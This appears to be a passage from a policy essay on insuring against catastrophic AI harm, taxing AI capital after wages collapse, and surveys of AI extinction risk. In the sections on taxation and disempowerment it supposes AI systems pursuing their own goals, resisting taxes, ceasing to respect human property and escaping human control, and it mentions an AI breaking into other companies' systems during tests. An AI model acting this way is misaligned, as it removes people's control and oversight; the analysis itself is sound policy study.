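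The best evidence that insurance improves safety, reviewed in the policy researcher Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, comes from the insurers' inspections. The pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and charges more to insure those they rate as riskier. Its ratings correlate with the safety regulator's reports. In 1981, premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core once in 400 reactor-years, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A review of actual incidents in 1992 found the insurers' figure more accurate.

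This shows that insurers can recognise danger, but not how much of it they removed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also supervise the same plants. The institute once got two senior executives dismissed by telling their board and the regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. Insurance strengthens this industry supervision, because an insurer owned by the power companies requires its members to belong to the institute. But nobody has separated the effect of insurance from the effects of the other supervision.

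### Trout's version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes applying most of this scheme to AI. Frontier developers alone would be strictly liable for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or could easily have caused one. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it.

He expects the companies that most underestimate the danger to lead an AI race, because more worried companies hold back. Compulsory insurance makes every developer pay according to an outsider's estimate of the danger. It would therefore affect even the developers in Guerreiro and colleagues' model who see no danger and so expect never to pay damages.

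The cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap well above its likely assets would weaken deterrence only slightly while keeping premiums affordable. He suggests that a limit much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. But a $200 billion cap would remove $300 billion of exposure for a company worth $500 billion, which violates Trout's condition that the cap should exceed what a company can pay.

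Lawmakers would also have to define an insurable "AI incident", and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as one. A radioactive release from a reactor is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to show that an attack on a power grid "easily could have" become a catastrophe, or that a particular model caused the attack.

In his later article, Trout compares two ways of writing the insurance requirement. If many companies had to hold about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would compete for customers, exclude the worst disasters and wait for claims to learn what to charge. The largest technology companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, and so avoid outside scrutiny.

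He would instead require only the few most advanced developers to each hold at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Captives wouldn't qualify, but developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and return any surplus to themselves. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a joint pool that charges higher premiums. Either way, one specialised insurer would have a strong reason to study a few large risks closely.

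When he wrote the later article, Trout was affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that develops standards and audits for AI insurers, though the company did not fund the article. His proposal would be a large change for the industry but small compared with the disasters in question, because $2 billion covers only 200 deaths at $10 million each.

### The terrorism scheme

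Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism as part of ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month did about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. The premium per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, though customers don't have to buy it, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains. The Treasury shares the losses from attacks that it certifies as terrorism.

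Under the terms Congress set in 2019, the Treasury pays only if insured losses exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays its own losses up to a retention equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. Above that, the Treasury pays 80% and the insurer 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. Beyond this cap, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its retention has to pay more.

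For example, an insurer with $5 billion of premiums has a retention of $1 billion. If it faces $6 billion in claims from an attack, it pays the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $5 billion, for a total of $2 billion, and the Treasury pays the other $4 billion. The government charges nothing in advance for this coverage, though it can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies.

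Once an insurer's losses reach its retention, each further dollar of damage costs it only 20 cents, so it has less reason to make customers protect their buildings. This moral hazard is tolerable for terrorism because landlords don't cause the attacks, and police and intelligence agencies do much of the prevention. An AI developer, by contrast, creates the danger and controls most of the precautions. A free federal backstop would therefore weaken the main restraint on the company best able to prevent the disaster.

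The programme has never had a claim, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. It has still proved hard to end. Congress has renewed it four times, and it now expires on 31 December 2027. When it briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office.

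As of 29 September, both houses of Congress had passed seven-year extensions of TRIA but still had to settle differences over thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. The actuary Cameron Hermann asks whether a scheme designed for physical attacks can realistically cover catastrophic cyberterrorism. The scheme fits AI accidents even less well, because an accident such as a model breaking into a power company during a test isn't terrorism.

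The two schemes spread losses over different groups, and neither group resembles the AI industry:

| | Nuclear | Terrorism | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who shares the loss | Owners of 95 reactors | Many insurers, the Treasury and commercial policyholders | A handful of developers, unless others join |
| Limit | About $16.3 billion per accident | $100 billion a year | None set |
| Who must remain able to pay | Owners of the other reactors | Most insurers and the Treasury | The other developers |

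If five AI developers shared losses as reactor owners do, each would owe about $3.3 billion for a $16.3 billion accident, which the largest could pay. For a $1 trillion disaster, each would owe $200 billion. The disaster might also lead to new restrictions on AI and scare investors away from the industry, so even the four developers that didn't cause it could lose much of their value just when they had to pay. Reactor owners face some of the same risk, but they can usually keep selling electricity while they pay.

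### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from the ordinary liability cover they sell to companies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI is only one part of a product. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. But an exclusion already on file can remove cover quickly, as happened when the US government's terrorism insurance backstop lapsed in 2014.

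Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Munich Re mainly covers models that perform worse than promised, while Armilla and some insurers in the Lloyd's of London market cover errors such as invented answers. Other insurers cover copyright claims or professional mistakes. These policies suit a bank whose chatbot gives a customer bad advice, but they don't provide the cover a frontier developer would need after a disaster.

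Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a frontier developer might obtain a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber policies. He expects ordinary insurers would not offer the required cover if the law set it much above $500 million. A $2 billion policy at 10% would cost $200 million a year, which large developers could afford if an insurer offered one.

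*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes what insurers would need first, including incident data, catastrophe models, technical standards and continuous monitoring. It treats the worst disasters separately, suggesting that covering them may take a mutual insurer for developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, makes four proposals, including a federal backstop modelled on Price–Anderson and introduced in stages. Allen wants a robust insurance market that speeds up the adoption of AI. That is a reasonable aim for hospitals and banks that can't get cover for ordinary mistakes. But it conflicts with reducing extinction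 risk if the backstop makes dangerous development cheaper, so the government would have to charge frontier developers for the protection and set conditions for receiving it.

The moral hazard exists even if a government refuses to create a backstop. A government can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let an essential industry collapse, so companies may already expect a rescue and take more risk. A formal scheme with premiums and inspections could make them more careful than they would be without one, but a free scheme would only strengthen their expectation of a rescue.

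### Insurers as private regulators

The Institute for Law & AI makes the hopeful case in a blog post, arguing that safer customers let an insurer offer lower premiums and win more business, and that every accident the insurer prevents after selling a policy saves it money. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on an OECD website, presents cyber insurance as the model. Cyber insurers send applicants long questionnaires about their security and charge less if their safeguards are good.

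Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw nearly the opposite lesson from cyber insurance in a 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. As Trout reports their argument, insurers struggle to judge a particular company's technical risk, so premiums depend heavily on things that are easy to check, such as its size and industry. The risk from a frontier AI developer would be even harder to judge. Suppose two developers of the same size pay the same premium, and one spends $100 million on better containment. If the insurer can't tell whether the containment works, that developer's premium won't fall.

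Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack particular safeguards, as many cyber insurers do with customers who protect accounts only with a password. Even a crude premium based on size makes a risky activity more expensive and may discourage some of it.

He also points to cyber insurers' financial record. In 2017 the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet the industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums in claims that year. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes mainly to the pandemic, and later returned to normal. But these figures measure whether insurers charged enough, which they can do without making any customer safer. Trout concedes that the figures are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual companies' risk, and that exclusions for catastrophes helped keep the business profitable.

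Pollution insurance offers more direct evidence. The studies Trout cites find that insurance for small, frequent pollution has sometimes led to more harm, while insurance for rare disasters, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, appears to have reduced it. An insurer with a lot at stake in one policy can justify the cost of inspecting the customer closely. This supports his preference for a few large AI policies, though AI models change far more from year to year than fuel tanks do.

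Competition can discourage insurers from paying to make developers safer, because a rival can then win a developer's business the next year with a lower premium. A single insurer avoids this problem but can create another under negligence law, where a company usually isn't liable if it follows industry practice. The insurer may then prefer to keep industry standards low, because higher ones would expose all its customers to more claims. Trout therefore wants strict liability alongside compulsory insurance.

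### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply money that insurers won't. A catastrophe bond is a loan that investors lose if a specified disaster happens, and insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes them for frontier AI. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and Gabriel Weil is the law professor who made the near-miss proposal.

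Suppose a developer issues a one-year bond for $1 billion. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money in safe government debt, which pays 4%, and the developer adds a payment of 5%, or $50 million. If no disaster happens, investors receive $1.09 billion. If a disaster happens, the entity releases up to $1 billion to pay for the damage. This money is available even if the developer goes bankrupt, which reduces the problem of limited assets. The AI Frontiers article adds that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence.

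Investors who put the chance of a total loss at 2% would expect to lose $20 million. The other $30 million would reward them for accepting a risk they can't estimate well. If the developer persuaded them that new safeguards had cut the chance to 1%, it could issue its next bond more cheaply. Investors would still want some extra reward, because an AI disaster might also bring down the technology shares they own. Hurricane bonds are attractive partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market.

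Defining the disaster that triggers payment is the hardest part of designing the bond. The bond could pay after a court award above a set amount, but litigation can take years. It could pay when total damage from AI passes a threshold, but someone would have to decide which damage AI had caused. Or it could pay when a measurable event happens, such as an AI gaining control of a certain amount of money or computing power. A reader on AI Frontiers asked what "control" would mean if the money was held in the name of a person who took orders from the AI.

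The Hugging Face break-in shows why the choice of payout trigger matters. A bond that paid only for large financial losses would have paid nothing, while one that paid whenever an AI broke into another company's systems might have released far more money than the damage required. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) leaves each bond's issuer to define the bad outcome. The proposal targets unpredictable behaviour by present-day AI and deliberately sets existential threats aside.

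The risk of extinction has almost no effect on the bond's price, because an investor chooses between the bond and ordinary government debt, and both would be worthless if everyone died. The bond therefore has to pay extra only for disasters that investors survive. If the chance of such a disaster is 1%, the fair extra payment is about 1%, whether the chance of extinction is zero or 10%. A low extra payment on AI catastrophe bonds could mean that investors expect few survivable disasters, but it would not be evidence that extinction is unlikely.

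### A government fee for uninsurable risks

A government could charge developers for risks that insurers and investors don't account for. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring developers to pay a fee before each training run above a certain size. The government would set the fee according to the expected harm and promise to cover disasters too large for private insurance. Trout acknowledges that governments would also be unable to pay after an existential catastrophe. For that risk, the fee is a Pigouvian tax, as he also describes it.

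In the nuclear scheme, the government once charged reactor owners for its promise by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an owner who made a plant safer paid no less. Trout wants the AI fee to depend on estimated danger, but the correct fee for extinction risk is enormous even when the probability is small. For a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it would be $80 billion per training run, the same amount that Weil's near-miss rule would charge on average. If the government counted only American lives, the fee would be $3.3 billion.

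Trout would get the estimates by surveying experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts say a disaster is more than 1% likely, but respondents predicted on average that only 15% would. Everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so answering honestly gives each expert the best chance of a bonus if most others do the same. The experts could still all be wrong, because the bonus encourages honesty but doesn't correct mistakes they share.

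Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring each company's own answers when calculating its fee. Because this could tempt companies to exaggerate the danger of their rivals' models, he would also include far more independent experts than companies and fine anyone who colluded. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests a simpler way to get estimates, by having insurers price hypothetical AI disasters as they already price hypothetical terrorist attacks for the government.

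The revenue would pay for safety research, which is the function of insurance that remains useful even if the danger is extinction. Trout would let developers help choose the projects through a matching rule that sets a project's total budget at the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If three developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $9 million, including $6 million from the government. If one developer gave $3 million alone, the government would add nothing. The rule directs public money towards research that several companies value, which might not include research showing that their models are too dangerous to release.

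## Tax revenue and redistribution after human labour loses its value

Trout's fee would charge developers for the danger they create. Governments also need taxes to fund schools, pensions and hospitals, and transformative AI would eliminate most of the wages they now tax. In Britain, income tax and national insurance bring in almost half of all tax receipts, corporation tax about 11% and capital gains tax about 4%, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*.

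Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what governments could tax once human labour loses its value. They treat taxes as a source of revenue and do not examine whether these taxes would also reduce existential risk.

### Why the usual advice depends on work

Economists usually advise governments to raise most of their money from wages and consumption, to tax most goods at the same rate, and to leave the normal return to capital untaxed. The normal return is the lowest expected return an investor will accept. Anything above it is a rent, which a government can tax heavily because the investor would have invested anyway.

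Taxing the normal return discourages saving. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years, but to only $243 if the government takes 40% of each year's return. A constant consumption tax takes the same share of spending now as in 30 years, so it gives savers no reason to spend early.

A tax on wages discourages work, and this is the main limit on how much governments can raise today. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

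s / (1 + εs),

where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. If ε is 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue, as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two thirds (roughly today's) | 75% | 50% |
| One third | 86% | 29% |
| One tenth | 95% | 9.5% |

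American tax revenue is about 25% of GDP. If wages fell to 10% of GDP, no tax on them could raise that much. But AI might also make output much larger, and if output grew tenfold, 9.5% of it would nearly equal today's entire GDP. A falling labour share therefore does not necessarily leave a government poorer than it is now. The risk to revenue is greatest if AI replaces workers quickly and adds little to output.

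### When wages shrink

In the first of Korinek and Lockwood's two stages, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. At this stage, governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes. A constant 25% tax on consumption is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. As wages disappear, the levy on wealth remains. People with savings may resent it, but they can't avoid it by saving less in future.

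Without wages, inequality comes from who owns the machines. If half the population owns everything and would spend $200,000 a year each, while the other half has nothing, the government can tax consumption and divide the revenue equally among everyone. A 100% tax leaves the owners consuming $150,000 each and the others $50,000. At 900%, the figures are $110,000 and $90,000. In the model, this redistribution does not shrink the economy.

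A 900% consumption tax would make shop prices ten times as high, and people would smuggle, barter and make things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept some tax on the normal return to capital if consumption taxes reach their limit. They also expect different rates for different goods to become worthwhile again. A uniform tax makes dishwashers more expensive but doesn't tax the time people spend washing up by hand, so a higher rate on washing-up liquid might partly offset this.

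Taxes on rents become more important too. Land, radio spectrum and orbital slots for satellites all earn money for their owners, and nobody can respond to a tax by producing less of them. But natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so even a 100% tax on that income would raise at most a fifth of what American governments collect. The monopoly profits of AI companies could be far larger, but it is difficult to tell how much of them is rent. Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion and only one succeeds, earning $120 billion. The winner's profit is $110 billion, but the ten together made only $20 billion on $100 billion invested. A 90% tax on the winner's profit would take $99 billion, and investors who expected that tax would not have put up the money.

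A finance ministry would consider a tax badly designed if it discouraged companies from competing for the prize, but in Gan's model of racing companies, that is the tax's whole purpose. Korinek and Lockwood's advice on compute taxes conflicts with safety in a similar way, because they would leave such taxes mostly for the second stage and exempt AI development.

### Harvesting from capital that AI owns

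In the second stage, AI systems absorb most of what the economy produces, leaving little consumption for a government to tax. This could happen because a few owners have all they want and let their AI companies reinvest nearly everything, or because AI systems accumulate resources for their own goals. A government then has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood (2025) compare this in their workshop slides to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting more wood now leaves fewer trees to grow.

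Suppose AI systems own $100 trillion of capital and produce $25 trillion in a year. They spend $5 trillion on their own goals, which leaves $120 trillion. Each year the government takes a fixed share of what is left and gives it to people, who have no other income. The rest grows at the same rate the following year.

| Tax rate | People's total income in the first year | Ten years later | Thirty years later |
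| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $12 trillion | $311 trillion |
| 4% | $4.8 trillion | $20 trillion | $335 trillion |
| 11% | $13.2 trillion | $25 trillion | $95 trillion |
| 16.7% | $20 trillion | $20 trillion | $20 trillion |

The best rate depends on how patient people are. Let β be the weight they give to next year's well-being compared with this year's, which is 0.96 if they discount the future by about 4% a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, the government should choose the tax rate τ that maximises

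ln(τ) / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)².

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share each year, and the second is the cost of slower growth. The two balance when τ = 1 − β, so the best rate is 4%. This rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI systems are or on their preferences.

The 4% rate applies to the capital as well as the profit, so the tax is a larger share of the profit alone. In the example, $4.8 trillion is 24% of the $20 trillion by which the capital would otherwise have grown, close to the 21% federal tax on American company profits. An existing corporation tax could be a starting point for a harvesting tax, but it would have to be extended to the normal return, which is roughly exempt because companies can usually deduct interest and depreciation from their taxable profits.

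The best rate is higher if extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. At a curvature of 2, the middle case in Jones's table on how much risk to accept for growth, Korinek and Lockwood's more general formula gives about 11%. If the AI systems' capital could double every year instead of growing by 20%, the formula would give 31%, because future people would be so rich that an extra dollar would do much more good now than later.

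The model makes strong assumptions about ownership and enforcement. The AI owns all the capital, and its welfare doesn't count. The government can measure that capital, never changes the tax rate, and passes all the revenue on to people. The AI doesn't hide its assets or move them abroad, and it spends the same share of its resources on its own goals whatever the tax. If a government or charity ran the AI for everyone's benefit, no tax would be needed, because the AI could pay out 4% of its resources each year.

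### Owning shares before AI takes over the work

Korinek and Lockwood also discuss ways for the public to own part of the AI industry before wages collapse. A public wealth fund would buy shares in AI companies and use the returns to pay citizens or fund services. This works as insurance because the shares would gain most in the same future where wage taxes raise least. But paying every American $10,000 a year would take a fund of about $83 trillion, if the fund paid out 4% of its value annually. If the government bought $1 trillion of shares now, their value would have to rise more than 80-fold to reach that size.

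Universal basic capital gives shares directly to individuals, while a windfall clause would leave the shares with their present owners. A company that promised to give away half of its profits above $1 trillion a year, for example, would owe nothing today and $500 billion in a year when it earned $2 trillion. Such a promise is easy to make while those profits seem unlikely, but someone would later have to enforce it.

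In April 2026, OpenAI published proposals that its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Fortune (2026), they include higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly taxes on automated labour. OpenAI also wants a national wealth fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would invest in AI and distribute the returns to citizens. The Next Web (2026) compares the fund to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. OpenAI's summary of the proposals, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, gives no tax rates or fund size. Fortune reported that many readers questioned the company's motives.

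By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, a tax on exceptional AI profits makes sense early on if it falls on rents. A tax on automated labour is harder to justify as a source of revenue while people still consume most of the output, because it discourages useful investment. It might still encourage companies to develop machines that help workers instead of replacing them, but this matters only while many people work.

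Public ownership of AI companies could give voters a strong reason to oppose a pause in AI development, even one meant to improve safety, and none of these proposals resolves this problem. If every American's income depended on a $250,000 share of a fund invested in AI companies, a pause that cut the fund's value by 20% would cost each of them $50,000.

### Machines as the scarce resource

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, published in September, compare most of these instruments in one model. Production requires machines, K, which include chips and robots, and cognitive work, S, which people or AI can do. One version of their formula for output is

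Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ),

where α is the weight on machines and a negative θ means that neither input can easily replace the other. With α at 0.5 and θ at −1, equal amounts of machines and cognitive work each earn half of all income. If AI then makes cognitive work nine times as plentiful but nobody builds more machines, output rises by 80% and the machines' share of income rises to 90%. Cognitive work becomes cheap because there is so much of it.

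Growiec and colleagues conclude that once AI can do all essential work, only policies that spread the ownership of machines or the income from them will lastingly reduce inequality:

| Policy | Long-run effect once AI does all essential work |
| --- | --- |
| Universal basic capital | Makes both ownership and income more equal |
| Tax on machines, paid out equally | Makes income more equal, but ownership stays concentrated |
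| Land, energy or consumption tax, paid out equally | Makes income more equal, but less reliably |
| Token tax, paid out equally | None, because AI software earns a shrinking share of income |

The token tax may reduce inequality more than a tax on machines at first, since even fewer people own AI software. It fails later only if software keeps outgrowing hardware. Growiec and colleagues also assume that machines and cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run, but in the formula above, equal growth would keep their shares of income constant. A company with a monopoly on the best model might also keep charging a high price for it. The paper ranks the policies by direction and does not estimate how much each would reduce inequality.

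Universal basic capital has a political advantage over a tax that pays for a basic income (an equal, unconditional payment to everyone). Shares rise automatically with the value of the machines, while the owners of AI companies can lobby to hold down the payment. If capital income grew by 15% a year and the basic income by 10%, a payment that started at 10% of capital income would fall to 6.4% after ten years. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, or ownership would become concentrated again.

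The comparison also includes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the total production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. This would affect incomes much as a tax on machines would. It is the only policy in the comparison that directly limits how much AI capital companies can build, so it could also slow a dangerous race.

A country without AI companies may face the problems of the second stage much earlier. Growiec and colleagues point out that, in their model, domestic inequality is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the profits, because the money leaves the domestic economy either way.

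### Whether redistribution lowers existential risk

Governments already collect enough revenue to fund safety research without new taxes. Jones's minimum safety budget of 1% of GDP would take about 4% of the taxes that American governments collect now. Revenue from the taxes in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage would also come too late for this research, since companies would already have built the systems it was meant to make safe.

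Redistribution might help by preventing political instability. If AI put millions of people out of work with nothing to live on, the unrest could weaken governments just when they needed to supervise developers and negotiate with rival countries. This is plausible, but neither of the two papers tests it, and Growiec and colleagues take no position on the consequences of inequality. Korinek and Lockwood mention that work may contribute to political stability, in which case cash would replace only part of what people had lost. But redistribution could also reduce the pressure on governments to slow AI down, because people who have lost their jobs may demand a slowdown and a generous dividend might persuade them to drop that demand.

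*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the argument most closely linked to existential risk, that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI suddenly seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, customers and taxpayers. That need weakens as AI takes over these roles. A government funded by taxes on AI has less reason to keep its citizens educated and healthy, or to listen to them. Companies that gain economic power can use it to change laws and public opinion, which makes the loss of control harder to reverse.

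Korinek and Lockwood's second stage is an extreme case of this dependence, because people get their income from a government that gets its revenue from AI. Their planner passes on all the revenue because it has no other goal in the model. Kulveit and colleagues ask why a real government would keep doing so.

Consumption taxes wouldn't restore the old relationship if people could spend only what the government had first given them. Shares are better, because citizens would receive an income without asking the government for it every year. Even so, a shareholder has less power than a worker. Workers can reduce production by striking if a government mistreats them, but people who do no work couldn't disrupt production if it confiscated their shares.

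Political scientists have long made a similar argument about oil states, whose rulers can pay for police and handouts without relying on taxpayers, but the evidence is disputed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so it is a much milder test than an economy that needs no human labour.

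Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to the paper by saying he doubted this kind of failure would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system follow its users' intentions. People with loyal AI advisers could notice that they were losing influence and organise to stop it. This is reassuring for people who have such advisers and the power to act on their advice. It is less so if a few companies or officials control the best systems, because perfectly loyal AI would then strengthen them against everyone else.

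The tax system can therefore play only a secondary role in keeping governments accountable. Giving citizens shares early, while governments still need their work and votes, is more likely to work than promising them an income later. Elections, courts and human control of the police and army matter more, because they determine whether the shares are worth anything.

### Who can make an AI pay

Every tax requires a state that can identify the owner of an asset and compel payment. That power could disappear gradually. Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate their own capital. If people start with 90% of all capital, and theirs grows by 5% a year while the AI systems' grows by 15%, people will be more than 11 times as rich after 50 years but own only about 9% of the total. Inequality among people might fall as this happens, so the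 usual statistics would not show the shift.

The AI systems might then stop respecting human property. In that case, as Growiec and colleagues acknowledge, people would receive whatever income the systems gave them, possibly none, and redistribution policy would be irrelevant. Their comparison of policies assumes that the systems keep respecting human property.

Even a modest tax would give an AI a strong reason to resist. In the harvesting example, an AI as patient as people would give up 62% of its capital to be permanently free of the 4% tax. A government that expected to lose its power to tax should take more while it can. With a 5% chance each year of losing that power, the best rate in the simple version of the model rises from 4% to 8.8%, but a higher rate makes resistance more attractive. Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out this conflict because the AI in it always pays the tax.

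A government that loses its revenue from taxes on wages faces a fiscal crisis. It may cut pensions, borrow too much or introduce a new tax years too late, and many people may suffer. But its parliament can still change the law, and its tax inspectors can still seize a data centre if the owner refuses to pay. In an existential catastrophe, nobody has that power any more. Humanity could lose control of its future without any fiscal crisis, for example if an AI that no one could overrule paid every person $100,000 a year.

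## Estimating the probability and weighing an unbounded loss

A government needs to estimate how likely AI is to cause extinction before it can set a safety budget, a fee for training runs or the damages for a near miss, though it can redistribute income without that estimate. Economists have tried to derive the probability from expert surveys, hypothetical disaster scenarios and bond prices. They disagree about how a government should decide if it never finds a reliable number.

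### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The main question was how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered the same question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

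The answers vary widely. Across three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The minority with very high estimates pulls the mean above the median. Three experts who answered 1%, 10% and 44% would have the same median (10%) and mean (about 18%) as the survey. A government that trusted all three equally and wanted to minimise expected harm should use the mean, although news reports usually quote the median.

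The question also has no deadline, but a government needs to know the risk over a particular period to set a budget. If the 10% is spread evenly over a century, the risk in the next decade is about 1%, and Jones's corrected formula gives no safety spending. If the whole 10% falls within the next decade, the formula gives 15.8% of GDP a year. The answers also cover permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, so a government can't simply multiply the probabilities by the value of eight billion lives.

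Other groups have given very different answers to similar questions:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
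| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or disempowerment if development is unimpeded | 40–60% |

The first two rows come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites the 3% figure. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about existential risk, which probably explains much of its alarm.

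Selection may also skew the survey results. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. It drew the names from six leading publication venues, where frontier developers now publish less, so their staff are probably underrepresented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what AI will be able to do. These biases could raise or lower the estimate of extinction risk, because someone who expects rapid progress may expect great benefits or great danger.

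Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though the broader question covers every such case. The latest round has a similar inconsistency. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the automation of every occupation at 2098.

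Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to framing the question around extinction. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them and found little concern about extinction. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. Lashkari lists further problems, including probability compression, the tendency to move very small probabilities towards the middle of the scale. If someone who believed the risk was 1 in 10,000 wrote down 1%, a tax based on that answer would be 100 times too high.

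Nobody can check these estimates against past extinctions, and the record on easier questions isn't encouraging. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. This suggests that both groups underestimated AI progress, but it doesn't tell us whether they underestimated the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found little connection between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

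Surveying language models adds little evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median estimate was 10%, and 90% of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were trained on much of the same human writing, probably including reports of earlier surveys, so their answers are closer to a single estimate than to 241 independent ones.

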